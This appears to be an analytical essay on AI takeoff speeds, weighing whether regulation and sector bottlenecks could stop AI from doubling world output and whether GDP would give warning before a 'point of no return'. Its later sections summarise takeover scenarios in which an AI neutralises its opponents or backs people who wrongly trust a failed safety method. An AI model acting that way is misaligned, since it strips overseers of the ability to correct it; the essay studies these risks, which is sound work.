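Open borders are an imperfect comparison because most of the gain goes to the migrants, who have no vote in the country that would have to admit them. A government that allows data centres and robot factories can tax them and spend the money on its own citizens. The United Arab Emirates, one of Shulman's examples of a government that welcomes construction, has also realised much of the gain from migration. Roughly nine in ten of its residents are foreigners, though it rarely offers them citizenship.

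In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), Shulman developed the argument about competing countries. He agreed that rich countries restrict building at great cost, and that housing in New York or San Francisco can sell for several times what it costs to construct. But he said that China and Dubai put up whole cities quickly, and that governments have more reason to permit construction when it pays more. If the United States refused growth that could make its people millionaires, and the Emirates could multiply their incomes a hundredfold by allowing it, he expected the Emirates to go ahead and other governments to see the gains they were giving up.

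The definition concerns world output, so a small haven would have to grow by a very large factor to affect it. The Emirates produce about 0.5% of world output, so even a hundredfold increase there would raise the total by only about half. China produces about a sixth. If the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, China would have to grow more than sixfold in four years to double world output. A haven can start the boom, but a slow takeoff requires a large economy or many smaller ones to join it.

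Shulman also discussed nuclear power, a common example of a useful technology held back by regulation. He thought regulators had imposed safety costs that made it uncompetitive in most places, although it was already much safer than fossil fuels. Still, a country that built reactors anyway could gain only so much. France gets cheap electricity from its reactors, but it cannot supply the entire world, and its power is not ten times cheaper than power from fossil fuels. A country with an automated economy, by contrast, could expand at home, then into its trading partners, and eventually into the oceans and space. He made a similar point about genetically modified crops, which also offer no single country gains on that scale.

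Military competition adds to the pressure. Shulman said that the great powers all acquired nuclear weapons or relied on allies that had them, but no country lost the Cold War because it had too few civilian reactors. He expected an automated economy to attract some of the same strategic demand as nuclear weapons and to offer far larger economic gains than nuclear power. AI could also help people get through the existing rules by providing unlimited cheap legal help with the paperwork and by advising officials and voters.

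The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people might want to slow down if the economy doubled every few months, since they would be rich and have more to lose. Shulman thought this could happen and might be wise. He had reasonable hope that the world would not go at the maximum possible speed, and suggested that even someone very keen on growth might prefer a doubling every year to one every month. But each government would fear that others were going faster, so the great powers would have to agree to slow down. He was happy to debate whether the chance of such a slowdown was 10% or 90%. But he rejected the inference that, because a few rich, progressive cities restrict building, the world would give up the equivalent of an Industrial Revolution, and said that anyone arguing this had to "meet a higher burden".

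The interview's argument is stronger for the world after AGI than for the years before it, because it assumes AI that can do nearly everything people do at very low cost. Yudkowsky would say that everybody is dead by then. Weaker AI might raise a country's income by 10% or 20%, and the incentives to allow it look more like those for nuclear power or housing reform, which governments have often resisted. Competition should still move some of the computing industry, because a company in one country can use a data centre in another. It has much less effect on hospitals or local building, which have to be near the people who use them.

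### AI with an intermediate deployment lag

Even where AI is legal and profitable, people need time to put it to use. In his 2018 essay, Christiano accepted that this lag was long for current AI and would be short for powerful AI, but he expected systems with intermediate lags to come in between. As the lag shrinks, the economic effects should therefore build up before the most powerful systems arrive.

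Shulman thought AI's economic impact would rise more than in proportion to its abilities, because better AI can handle more of its own deployment. A program that only writes code needs people to connect it to a company's systems and redesign the work around it, but a more capable one can do some of this itself.

That an intermediate system exists does not guarantee that it gets used in time. If developers finish a system in year *t* and its lag is *L*(*t*) years, it comes into wide use in year

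*D*(*t*) = *t* + *L*(*t*)

The table gives two histories with the same four systems.

| Deployment lag | Gradual progress: finished, then in wide use | Rapid progress: finished, then in wide use |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | year 0, year 6 | year 0, year 6 |
| 4 years | year 4, year 8 | year 1, year 5 |
| 2 years | year 8, year 10 | year 2, year 4 |
| none | year 12, year 12 | year 3, year 3 |

If progress is gradual, each system comes into wide use before the next, and the effects on the economy grow for six years before the strongest system is in use. With rapid progress, the strongest system is in use in year 3, when the other three are still one to three years from wide use. Intermediate systems come into wide use first only if the lag shrinks by less than one year per year. Christiano's argument, like his wider case for a slow takeoff, therefore depends on AI improving slowly enough.

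The table understates his case in one respect, because the work of deploying one system often helps with the next. A company that has built an AI model into its software can replace it with a better model in days. Christiano made a similar point in the first debate about the true self-driving car, which Yudkowsky expected officials to approve too late. Christiano thought self-driving cars would very likely be widespread by the time a company developed the true one, so the question was whether the company could install its improvements in them. Similarly, a licensed doctor who passes on a machine's advice does not need a new licence to use a better machine.

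Yudkowsky answered that the lag comes largely from regulators and slow institutions, and he did not expect it to fade smoothly as AI improved. He has a good point about closed sectors. Better AI may shorten the time a hospital needs to retrain its staff, but not the two years a regulator might require for collecting trial data.

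## How much closed sectors can hold back total output

Suppose regulators keep some sectors closed to AI, however good it becomes. The effect on total output then depends on how much of the economy those sectors make up and how readily people can substitute other goods and services for theirs. If the closed sectors produce a tenth of output, the rest can easily double the total. If they produce half, a doubling may be impossible even when AI makes everything else almost free.

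### The closed share and the elasticity

Let a share *s* of the economy be closed, with its output fixed, and let AI multiply the output of the rest by *A*. Economists usually combine the two parts with a constant elasticity of substitution, *σ*:

*Y* = [*s* + (1 − *s*)*A*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Total output *Y* starts at 1. The elasticity measures how readily buyers switch between the two kinds of goods. If it is one half, a 10% rise in the relative price of closed goods cuts their sales by about 5% relative to open ones. If it is very large, the formula becomes plain addition, as in Christiano's model of AI and human output.

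At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes

*Y* = *A*^(1 − *s*)

and total output doubles when *A* = 2^(1/(1 − *s*)). There is no upper limit, although a large closed share makes progress slow.

At an elasticity of one half, it becomes

*Y* = 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*A*)

As *A* grows, the second term in the bracket approaches zero, so total output can never exceed 1/*s*. The table shows how much the open part must grow for total output to double, and the yearly growth rate needed to do this in four years. Where no amount of growth is enough, the table gives the limit that total output approaches.

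| Closed share *s* | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 times (21% a year) | 2.25 times (22% a year) | 2.6 times (27% a year) |
| 30% | 2.7 times (28% a year) | 3.5 times (37% a year) | impossible (limit 1.7) |
| 50% | 4 times (41% a year) | impossible (limit 2) | impossible (limit 1.3) |
| 70% | 10 times (78% a year) | impossible (limit 1.4) | impossible (limit 1.2) |

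The elasticity hardly matters when the closed share is small, but when the share is 30% or more, it determines whether total output can double.

Closed sectors do usually grow a little. If they grow by 3% a year and the elasticity is one half, a half-closed economy can double in four years only if the open half grows ninefold, or 73% a year. For comparison, the American information industry grew by about 7% a year between 2021 and 2024.

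### Doubling output and leaving the trend

Shulman claimed that AI chatbots could more than double GDP even with strong Baumol effects. The open sectors he listed that official figures measure separately make up about 37% of American GDP. If all other sectors were closed, these would have to grow 6.5-fold to double GDP at an elasticity of substitution of one. At an elasticity of one half, they could raise GDP by at most 59%, which is less than Shulman claimed.

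But he did not think that everything else was closed. He saw law as the main limit in two large sectors, health care and construction, which together make up about 12% of GDP. If only those are closed, the open sectors need to grow 2.3-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, and 2.8-fold at 0.3. The outcome therefore depends on the remaining half of the economy, which includes government, education, professional services and housing.

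Housing supports Yudkowsky's objection more than the size of the construction industry suggests. Roughly an eighth of American GDP is rent, including the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. The real output of housing can grow only about as fast as the stock of houses, and planning rules limit that growth.

Yudkowsky mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until the end, which is a stronger claim than that output would not double. Suppose closed sectors grow by 3% a year and AI makes open ones enormously productive. Total growth then stays at or below 5% a year over four years only if at least about 93% of the economy is closed, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, or 84% if the elasticity is 0.3. If half the economy is closed and the elasticity is 0.5, the open half can grow by only about 7% a year before total growth passes 5%.

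Closed sectors can thus easily prevent a four-year doubling, but they cannot easily keep output near its trend. To argue that output would stay near its trend, Yudkowsky must also assume that AI would have little effect in the sectors where it is legal, because it is too limited or has too little time.

### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones give farming and manufacturing as examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Farms became so productive that food got cheap, and people spent most of the savings on other things. Sectors with slow productivity growth, including many services, took a growing share of spending.

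The formula shows the same pattern for an economy that is half closed, with an elasticity of one half. When the open half's output has grown tenfold, its share of spending has fallen from 50% to 9%, so doubling that output again raises the total by only 5%. In the long run, the whole economy grows at about the pace of its slowest essential part.

Real GDP reflects this pattern because statistical offices weight the growth of each product by its share of spending and keep updating the weights. Suppose a household spends $100, half of it on goods that AI can make and half on goods that it can't. If AI makes its goods ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost $55, so the household's income can buy 82% more. If AI makes them 10,000 times cheaper, the purchases cost just over $50, and the income can buy about 100% more. The much better technology in the second case adds little, because after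 the tenfold price cut the household has only $5 left to save on AI-made goods.

This is a fair measure for the household, which gains little when an already low price falls a thousandfold, but a poor one for tracking what AI can do.

A sudden change causes the opposite problem. American statisticians calculate growth once at the old prices and once at the new ones, then take the geometric mean. Suppose the open half of the economy raises its output tenfold within one measuring period, again with an elasticity of one half. The relative price of its goods falls to a hundredth of its former level. Total output rises 5.5-fold at the old prices and by 9% at the new ones, so measured output rises 2.4-fold. If the same tenfold increase is spread evenly over four years, with new weights each year, measured output rises only about 1.9-fold.

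The same physical change can therefore count as a one-year doubling if it is sudden but not as a four-year doubling if it is gradual, which biases Christiano's test towards finding a fast takeoff. The error is smaller in American data, because the agency updates its weights every quarter, than in European data, where offices mostly use only the previous year's prices.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider other ways the figures might go wrong. Official agencies are slow to include new products, and they may sample too rarely to catch a short burst of growth. Free services such as Wikipedia add to welfare without adding much to GDP, but one estimate they cite finds that counting free content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. Later revisions of GDP also show no consistent bias in the early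 figures. Erdil and Besiroglu judge it unlikely that measurement error would hide explosive growth (more than 30% a year).

### Measured elasticities

Nobody has measured the elasticity between sectors open to AI and sectors closed to it. The nearest estimates are of the elasticity between farming, manufacturing and services. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020) estimates it at 0.26 from the spending of American households between 1999 and 2010, and at 0.57 from employment in 39 countries since the Second World War. All the paper's main estimates are below one.

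They also found that incomes explain more of the shift between sectors than prices do. Even at constant prices, households spend a larger share on services and a smaller share on food as they grow richer. If AI makes people richer and the services they want are in closed sectors, those sectors' share will rise even faster than the formula implies.

The answer also depends on what counts as a sector. *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2013) gives the example of a cotton shirt. The shirt's whole price belongs to manufacturing if sectors are measured by final spending, but is split among the farm that grew the cotton, the factory and the shop if they are measured by value added. Using American data from 1947 to 2010, the paper estimates an elasticity of 0.85 by final spending and 0.002 by value added. The second estimate is indistinguishable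 from zero, which means that people consume the value added of the three sectors in nearly fixed proportions.

The usual shares of GDP, including those for Shulman's list, are shares of value added, so the lower estimate fits them better, which would support Yudkowsky's argument. But farming, manufacturing and services are very broad categories, and a closed sector may have much closer substitutes than a whole category does. Someone who can't afford a flat in San Francisco can move to Texas, and a patient may accept a machine's advice instead of seeing a doctor. People also find more substitutes over ten years than over four.

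Economists have often estimated a related number, the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a meta-analysis that supports a value of 0.3 and newer studies that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. In Jones and Tonetti's model, these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms can respond to costly labour by automating more tasks as well as by adding machines to those already automated. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks.

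Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3%. An elasticity above one would normally have made the share grow as computing became cheaper. This is good evidence about machines that do a limited set of tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that keeps taking on new ones, and Jones and Tonetti find that most past growth came from moving machines into new tasks.

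### When workers and capital can move

The formula so far keeps the output of closed sectors fixed. In practice, when AI takes over some work, the people who used to do it can do something else. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what happens if all the freed workers and equipment move to the tasks that AI cannot do. If a fraction *f* of tasks stays closed and the rest become practically free, output rises to

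*Y* = (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

At an elasticity of one half, this limit is 1/*f*², compared with 1/*f* when closed output is fixed. An economy that is half closed could then quadruple instead of doubling, and one with only a tenth of its tasks closed could grow a hundredfold.

Whether workers can move into a closed sector depends on what the law forbids. If it only requires that teachers and nurses be human, schools and hospitals can still hire more of them. Extra workers don't help in housing, Yudkowsky's favourite example, when the law bans building on the land. Medicine is somewhere in between, since hospitals could employ more people but a doctor takes about ten years to train. Over the four years in Christiano's test, much of the gain from moving workers would come too late.

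The result also assumes that automated work is almost unlimited. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if AI supplied only nine times the present input on each task, even full automation would raise output no more than about tenfold. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, far fewer than the human workforce. Chip production has to grow a great deal before closed sectors, rather than computing hardware, become the main limit on output.

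### Economists' models of automation

Aghion and his co-authors model production as a set of tasks that people or machines can do, and ask whether automation can make growth explode if some tasks still need people. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, growth can't explode, because the scarce human tasks eventually determine total output. If the elasticity is exactly one, growth can explode for some values of the other parameters, even while people still do half of the tasks in production and in research.

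In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost everything ends up automated, yet growth stays at an ordinary rate and workers still earn about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them have become so valuable. The number of jobs AI can do can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on growth. But according to Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature, models robustly imply that growth would rise dramatically if the last human tasks were automated too.

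Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for the tasks that hold output back. They calculate what would happen if AI did some fixed part of present work with infinite productivity, and everything else stayed the same:

- Software is about 2% of American GDP. Automating it would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of one half, and by about 6% at 0.75.
- Cognitive work that people could do remotely is, they suppose, about a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth at 0.3, by half at 0.5, and more than threefold at 0.75.
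- If AI automated 95% of all tasks and the other 5% stayed closed for ever, output would rise about 3.6-fold at 0.3.

They then simulate growth with a feedback loop, in which automation produces more ideas, which allow more automation. In one version, machines improve at their historical pace across American business, and growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

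Jones and Tonetti call the faster version an extreme, but it still starts with machines taking over only about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, automating half the tasks would take 17 years. Someone who expects AI to match the best human experts within a few years will reject that pace. The model uses the historical speed of automation to calculate the consequences, so it is not an argument against their view.

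Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, makes this objection in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicting growth of at least 30% by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. Both explanations seem right. At an elasticity of 0.3, even instant automation of a third of the economy adds less than a fifth to output, so fast automation is not enough by itself to produce large growth. But AI that keeps taking on new tasks also removes weak links.

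Growth is much faster in other recent models. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) assume that progress in each field of research speeds up the others and that higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti and their critics disagree over this same condition, and a legal ban would keep it from being met.

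Investment can also shrink bottlenecks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model an economy in which machines learn from the data that production generates. When tasks are complements, capital flows to the tasks with the least data because they hold back the rest. Those tasks then generate more data, and automation keeps rising. Investment can ease a data shortage in this way, but it can't ease a planning rule unless the money goes into changing the rule.

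Tom Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast it affects the world. He describes an extreme case much like Yudkowsky's, in which regulation prevents nearly all economic impact until an AI suddenly takes control. In his own model the bottleneck is physical. With the present stock of machines, buildings and technology, an unlimited supply of thinking would raise GDP only about fourfold, which is still two doublings. Keeping AI out of physical work would therefore limit growth later than closing half the economy to AI would.

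Low elasticities do not make AI safer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward. An AI has to be good at nearly everything to make the economy boom, but someone could use one that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory and do enormous damage. Jones is writing about misuse by people, whereas Yudkowsky fears an AI acting for itself. The economics supports both concerns equally, since it allows dangerous abilities to come well before visible growth.

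### What regulation has cost in the past

An industry can stagnate for decades under heavy regulation. By official figures, output per worker in American construction is lower than it was around 1970, though it has risen greatly in most other industries. Regulation is probably part of the reason, but nobody knows how large a part. Construction productivity has also grown slowly in countries with quite different rules.

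The effect on total output is much smaller. Construction is about 4% of American GDP. If better rules had made it 2.5 times as productive, GDP would be about 3% higher at an elasticity of one half and 4% higher at one. These figures leave out what workers would gain by moving to expensive cities where they could earn more, and that gain may be larger.

Nuclear power is similar. Utilities and mining make up less than 3% of American GDP, so even free electricity would directly add only about 3% to output at an elasticity of one half. Very cheap power could also create new industries, which the formula leaves out. But France built enough reactors to supply about two-thirds of its electricity, and it is not richer than Germany, which has closed all of its reactors. These cases support Yudkowsky's belief that governments will tolerate waste for a very long time, but they don't show that governments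 will give up a doubling of output, because no single technology they restricted could have produced one.

As an example of a technology with much larger stakes, Erdil and Besiroglu use the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which Britain tried to keep to itself by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. Britain finally repealed the bans as futile. The comparison is imperfect because Britain was trying to stop foreigners, rather than its own citizens, from using the machines. But it suggests that people find ways around restrictions when they have a lot to gain.

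They conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. Like Shulman, they think nuclear weapons are a better comparison than nuclear energy. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but haven't stopped it. They also expect AI to become cheaper to train, so enforcing a ban would require increasing surveillance.

But their conclusion covers decades, and they accept that regulation may delay AI's effects. Yudkowsky's argument needs a delay of only a few years if a lethal system is close. A ban that people began to evade after ten years would therefore last long enough for his argument, even though they would count it as a failure.

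They also point out that tasks can stay with people for reasons other than law. If AI systems invent facts or pursue the wrong goals, firms will keep people in charge of important decisions, which has the same effect on output as a legal barrier. They think explosive growth might well not happen if a quarter of tasks stayed with people and the elasticity were about one third. By their formula, output could still rise eightfold. That is three doublings, so if the rise were spread evenly over more than 12 years, each doubling would take more than four years.

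### Closed sectors that open gradually

Governments may also open sectors one after another. Suppose that the closed share shrinks by the same amount each year until it reaches zero at date *T*, and that AI makes everything in the open part practically free. If the output of the remaining closed sectors is fixed, total output follows

*Y* ∝ (*T* − *t*)^(−*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

This is the hyperbolic curve from the discussion of Christiano's definition, with an exponent of *σ*/(1 − *σ*). If the sectors open over a long enough period, takeoff on this curve is slow when the exponent is at least one half, which means an elasticity of at least one third. Below that elasticity, each sector that opens adds little to output until the last few, when output rises sharply. At an elasticity of 0.3, takeoff only just counts as fast, even though the law changes at a steady pace.

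If freed workers and capital move into the closed sectors immediately, the exponent is 1/(1 − *σ*), which is above one. The takeoff is then slow at any elasticity below one, provided again that the sectors open slowly enough. The opening must take at least about five years at an elasticity of one half and about 11 years at 0.85. Erdil and Besiroglu find that gains are similarly delayed towards the end when machines take over tasks at a constant rate, and more so at lower elasticities.

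So regulation can produce the sharp break that Yudkowsky expects without any AI defying the law, but only if the elasticity is low and workers cannot change sector. In that case the break comes from governments lifting the last restrictions, and is not evidence that AI has become dangerous.

### The values each side needs

The table shows the largest share of the economy that can be closed to AI while still allowing AI to double total output, if AI is unlimited in all other sectors. The two right-hand columns differ in whether freed workers and capital can move into the closed sectors.

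| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Closed output fixed | Freed workers and capital move in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | American households (Comin and colleagues) | 14% | 60% |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti's assumption | 20% | 62% |
| 0.5 | illustration | 50% | 71% |
| 0.57 | 39 countries (Comin and colleagues) | 59% | 74% |
| 0.85 | American final spending (Herrendorf and colleagues) | 88% | 90% |

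At the value-added estimate of 0.002, the two limits are about 0% and 50%.

Yudkowsky can rule out a doubling only if the closed sectors' share of the economy is above these limits. If the elasticity is 0.3 and closed sectors cannot expand, health care, construction and housing would make up a large enough share. If the elasticity is nearer 0.6, or if people can move between sectors, well over half the economy would have to be closed. For Shulman and Christiano to be right, the closed share must be safely below the limit, and the open sectors must also grow by something like 25–40% a year for four years. An elasticity between 0.3 and 0.6 seems the most reasonable guess, and within that range either side could be right about the doubling.

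Regulation alone is a much weaker reason to expect the roughly normal growth that Yudkowsky forecasts. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, governments would have to close more than four-fifths of the economy to a very capable AI to keep growth near normal, and no sector-by-sector count comes near that share.

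## Whether GDP would give warning in time

If regulation does not keep AI out of GDP, people watching the growth figures would get some warning of a takeoff. The additive model of AI and human output shows roughly how much. If human output grows by 3% a year and AI output triples each year, world growth passes 9% a year about three years before the first one-year doubling begins. The warning shrinks to about two years if AI output grows fivefold each year, and to a little over one if it grows tenfold. The takeoff in which AI output triples each year counts as slow, but it gives people only about one more year of warning than the fivefold case, which counts as fast.

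GDP would give warning of an explosion in output, but people who worry about AI mostly want warning before they lose the ability to do anything about it. They may lose that ability before output explodes.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, defines the point of no return as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It might be the day a hostile system builds swarms of microscopic robots. He thinks it will probably come much earlier, when developers deploy the system or finish training it, or even years before, if weaker AI has already changed events for the worse. He also expects people to lose influence gradually rather than on a single day.

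Faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of what AI can do, and each follows some time after the abilities that cause it. Suppose AI that can speed up the economy exists at date *G* and takes *n* years to do so, while AI that can end human control exists at date *P* and takes *m* years. The warning that output gives, in years, is

*W* = (*P* + *m*) − (*G* + *n*)

Suppose the useful AI arrives four years before the dangerous one. If the useful AI takes six years to spread and the dangerous one takes only one, *W* is −1, meaning people lose control a year before growth picks up.

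Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time, because they would have to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar. "Variance and uncertainty are on my side," he writes. Uncertainty does make output an unreliable guide, but it gives no reason by itself to think that the point of no return comes first. Kokotajlo thinks that order is likely too, and he needs particular scenarios to support it.

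In several of these scenarios, the dangerous skill is easier or cheaper to produce than the useful one. AI may learn to win wars or political struggles before it can do most jobs. New abilities also tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run cannot replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might pay that much for one that guides its decisions. Causing a catastrophe may be easier still. Kokotajlo counts dozens of actors who could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none who could speed up world growth.

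In other scenarios, an AI might take power before it could accelerate the economy. To accelerate the economy, people have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anything, only to neutralise its opponents, whom Kokotajlo described in 2020 as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. If its developers' safety method had failed, it could support the respected people who already believed that the method worked. Neutralising its opponents may be harder now that Christiano, one of the worried researchers, sits on OpenAI's nonprofit board.

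Some of the scenarios don't require hostile AI. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems secret, so that nobody uses them to raise output. A company that dismisses the risks might use its AI to win the argument about them, or persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people can no longer solve the problem together. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's regulatory barriers as another possibility. Kokotajlo's case against using GDP as an alarm would therefore hold even if Shulman were right about every sector in his survey.

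Christiano was not convinced when the two discussed the essay. He still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because he thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could then deploy a system and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before a substantially better version existed. This is the strongest reply because it gives a reason for *n* to be small. It is convincing for software, which can reach millions of users in days, but less so for factories and power stations, which people still have to build.

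### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo's main historical case is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output still seemed to be on the path it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Anyone outside Europe who relied on world output for warning would have reacted at least 150 years too late. Christiano compared a slow takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo replied that, on this comparison, the equivalent of the colonial conquests would happen before growth noticeably accelerates.

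One commenter objected that growth was already abnormal by 1700. The population of the United Kingdom grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. World population had grown by less than 0.1% a year in every earlier period for which the commenter had figures. Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world total, and decided the case supported his view less than he had thought.

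Even so, British growth figures would not have helped the Aztecs, whose empire fell in 1521. The conquest itself is the weaker part of the analogy, because Cortés had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed a large part of the population. His success is therefore poor evidence of what a technological lead can do without such help.

### What people want from a slow takeoff

Christiano chose output as a barometer for other effects of AI. Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the effects themselves. He looks at the period just before the point of no return and asks how far five conditions hold:

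- Smaller failures happen before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- The important AI systems differ from one another, instead of all being adapted copies of one model.
- Many more people are alarmed about the risk.
- Many projects have advanced AI, not just a few.
- The world is in disorder, with new technologies and important events arriving fast.

A commenter, Ofer, proposed adding a foreseeability condition, which fails if somebody builds a transformative system when most influential people think one is very unlikely to be built within a year.

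These conditions can be present in a takeoff that the output test classifies as fast, and absent in one it classifies as slow. Kokotajlo gives a scenario for each. In the first, technologies take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Everybody can see weaker AI making enormous profits, alarming failures are common, and many groups compete. But an AGI passes the point of no return before the earlier inventions have raised growth, which then jumps from 3% a year to 300%. Christiano's test classifies this takeoff as fast, though people had years of warning.

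In the other scenario, a government takes over all the major computing centres in its country and works with a leading company to build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. Costs then fall gradually, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff counts as slow under the test, even though growth accelerated too late to serve as a warning.

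The second scenario is more damaging to Christiano's definition, because a forecast of "slow takeoff" would have been correct but falsely reassuring. Kokotajlo expects his conditions to correlate somewhat with the output test, but not very strongly. He accepts that his own definition has no precise criteria, so two people could live through the same takeoff and disagree about which kind it was.

### The productivity J-curve

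Output can also lag when firms are free to adopt AI and are doing so. In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. These required costly restructuring, so they may at first have reduced output, productivity and employment.

Part of the fall comes from how statisticians measure output. Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that firms adopting a major new technology put people and money into reorganising, training and learning. National accounts include the cost of this effort but mostly leave out what it creates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson therefore argue that measured productivity is too low while firms invest and too high later, when the investment pays off. The gap between the standard and corrected figures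 forms a J-shaped curve over time. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) look for this pattern outside the United States in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*.

Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning the firm's work around AI, and production falls to 95. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the firm makes 115. Official figures would show a 5% fall followed by a 21% rise. If the accounts had counted the redesign as output, valued at its cost, they would have shown no change and then a 15% rise.

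The same arithmetic limits how much growth the J-curve can hide. If a share *θ* of the economy's effort goes into investment that the accounts miss, measured output is (1 − *θ*) times true output. A constant share has no effect on measured growth, so the share must keep rising to hide an acceleration. For 10% growth to be measured as 3%, the share would have to rise from zero to about 6% in the first year and 23% by the fourth. For a four-year doubling to be measured as 3% annual growth, it would have to reach 44%. The J-curve could easily hide the first year or two of an acceleration, but it is very unlikely to hide a doubling.

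It also makes a takeoff look more abrupt by lowering measured growth early and raising it later. In a borderline case, this could make a slow takeoff count as fast under Christiano's test.

The harder problem for someone who wants an alarm is that flat productivity could mean either that AI is doing little or that firms are making the investments that come before a boom. Economists disagree about where the United States is on the curve. Imas thinks productivity may still be on the way down. Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, says the country is already entering a "harvest phase", according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*.

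GDP could also give false alarms. American productivity rose sharply and then fell back during the pandemic, and Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, attributes most of this to changes in who was working and how fully firms used their capacity. A burst of investment can also raise output per worker for a while without any improvement in technology. For this reason, RAND, a research organisation, recommends total factor productivity as a broader measure, though the J-curve distorts it too.

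### The bet on 10% growth

Yudkowsky's more basic complaint to Christiano was that the talk about GDP was probably "concealing some kind of important crux", because caring about GDP felt alien to him. His forecast rested on AI suddenly reaching real generality or a threshold of self-improvement. Christiano accepted that this was the real disagreement. He thought such models of AI were "bonkers" and would have loved to bet about them, but they seemed to imply few predictions that differed from his own about the years before the sudden change.

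Christiano kept returning to money because he had found no other general way to tell whether an advance was a big deal that people cared about. Without a general measure, they had to argue about each example separately. If Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a sudden leap, Christiano could answer that a single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, an earlier program, so a large company was bound to leap ahead. Using economic value, they could compare advances in Go, translation and coding on one scale. Christiano seems right that they needed something both of them could observe, even though GDP, as Yudkowsky said, does not seem to be what they disagreed about.

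Christiano therefore suggested betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year "before doom". He thought this very likely, though it might happen too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky thought this was hard to bet on, because Christiano would win as soon as the growth figures came in, while he himself could win only when the world ended and nobody was left to pay him or admit he had been right. Yudkowsky saw a tiny benefit in winning even six months before the end. Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months, but expected the truth to be clearer by then whether or not they had bet.

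Paying in advance solves half of the problem. Yudkowsky already had a bet of this kind with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him at the start and gets back a larger sum if AI has not ended the world by 2030. Christiano could likewise have paid Yudkowsky in 2021 and collected more after a year of 10% growth. But if neither 10% growth nor doom arrived for decades, Yudkowsky would keep the money without having been right. A deadline would not fix this, because a decade with neither outcome would not show that either of them was right.

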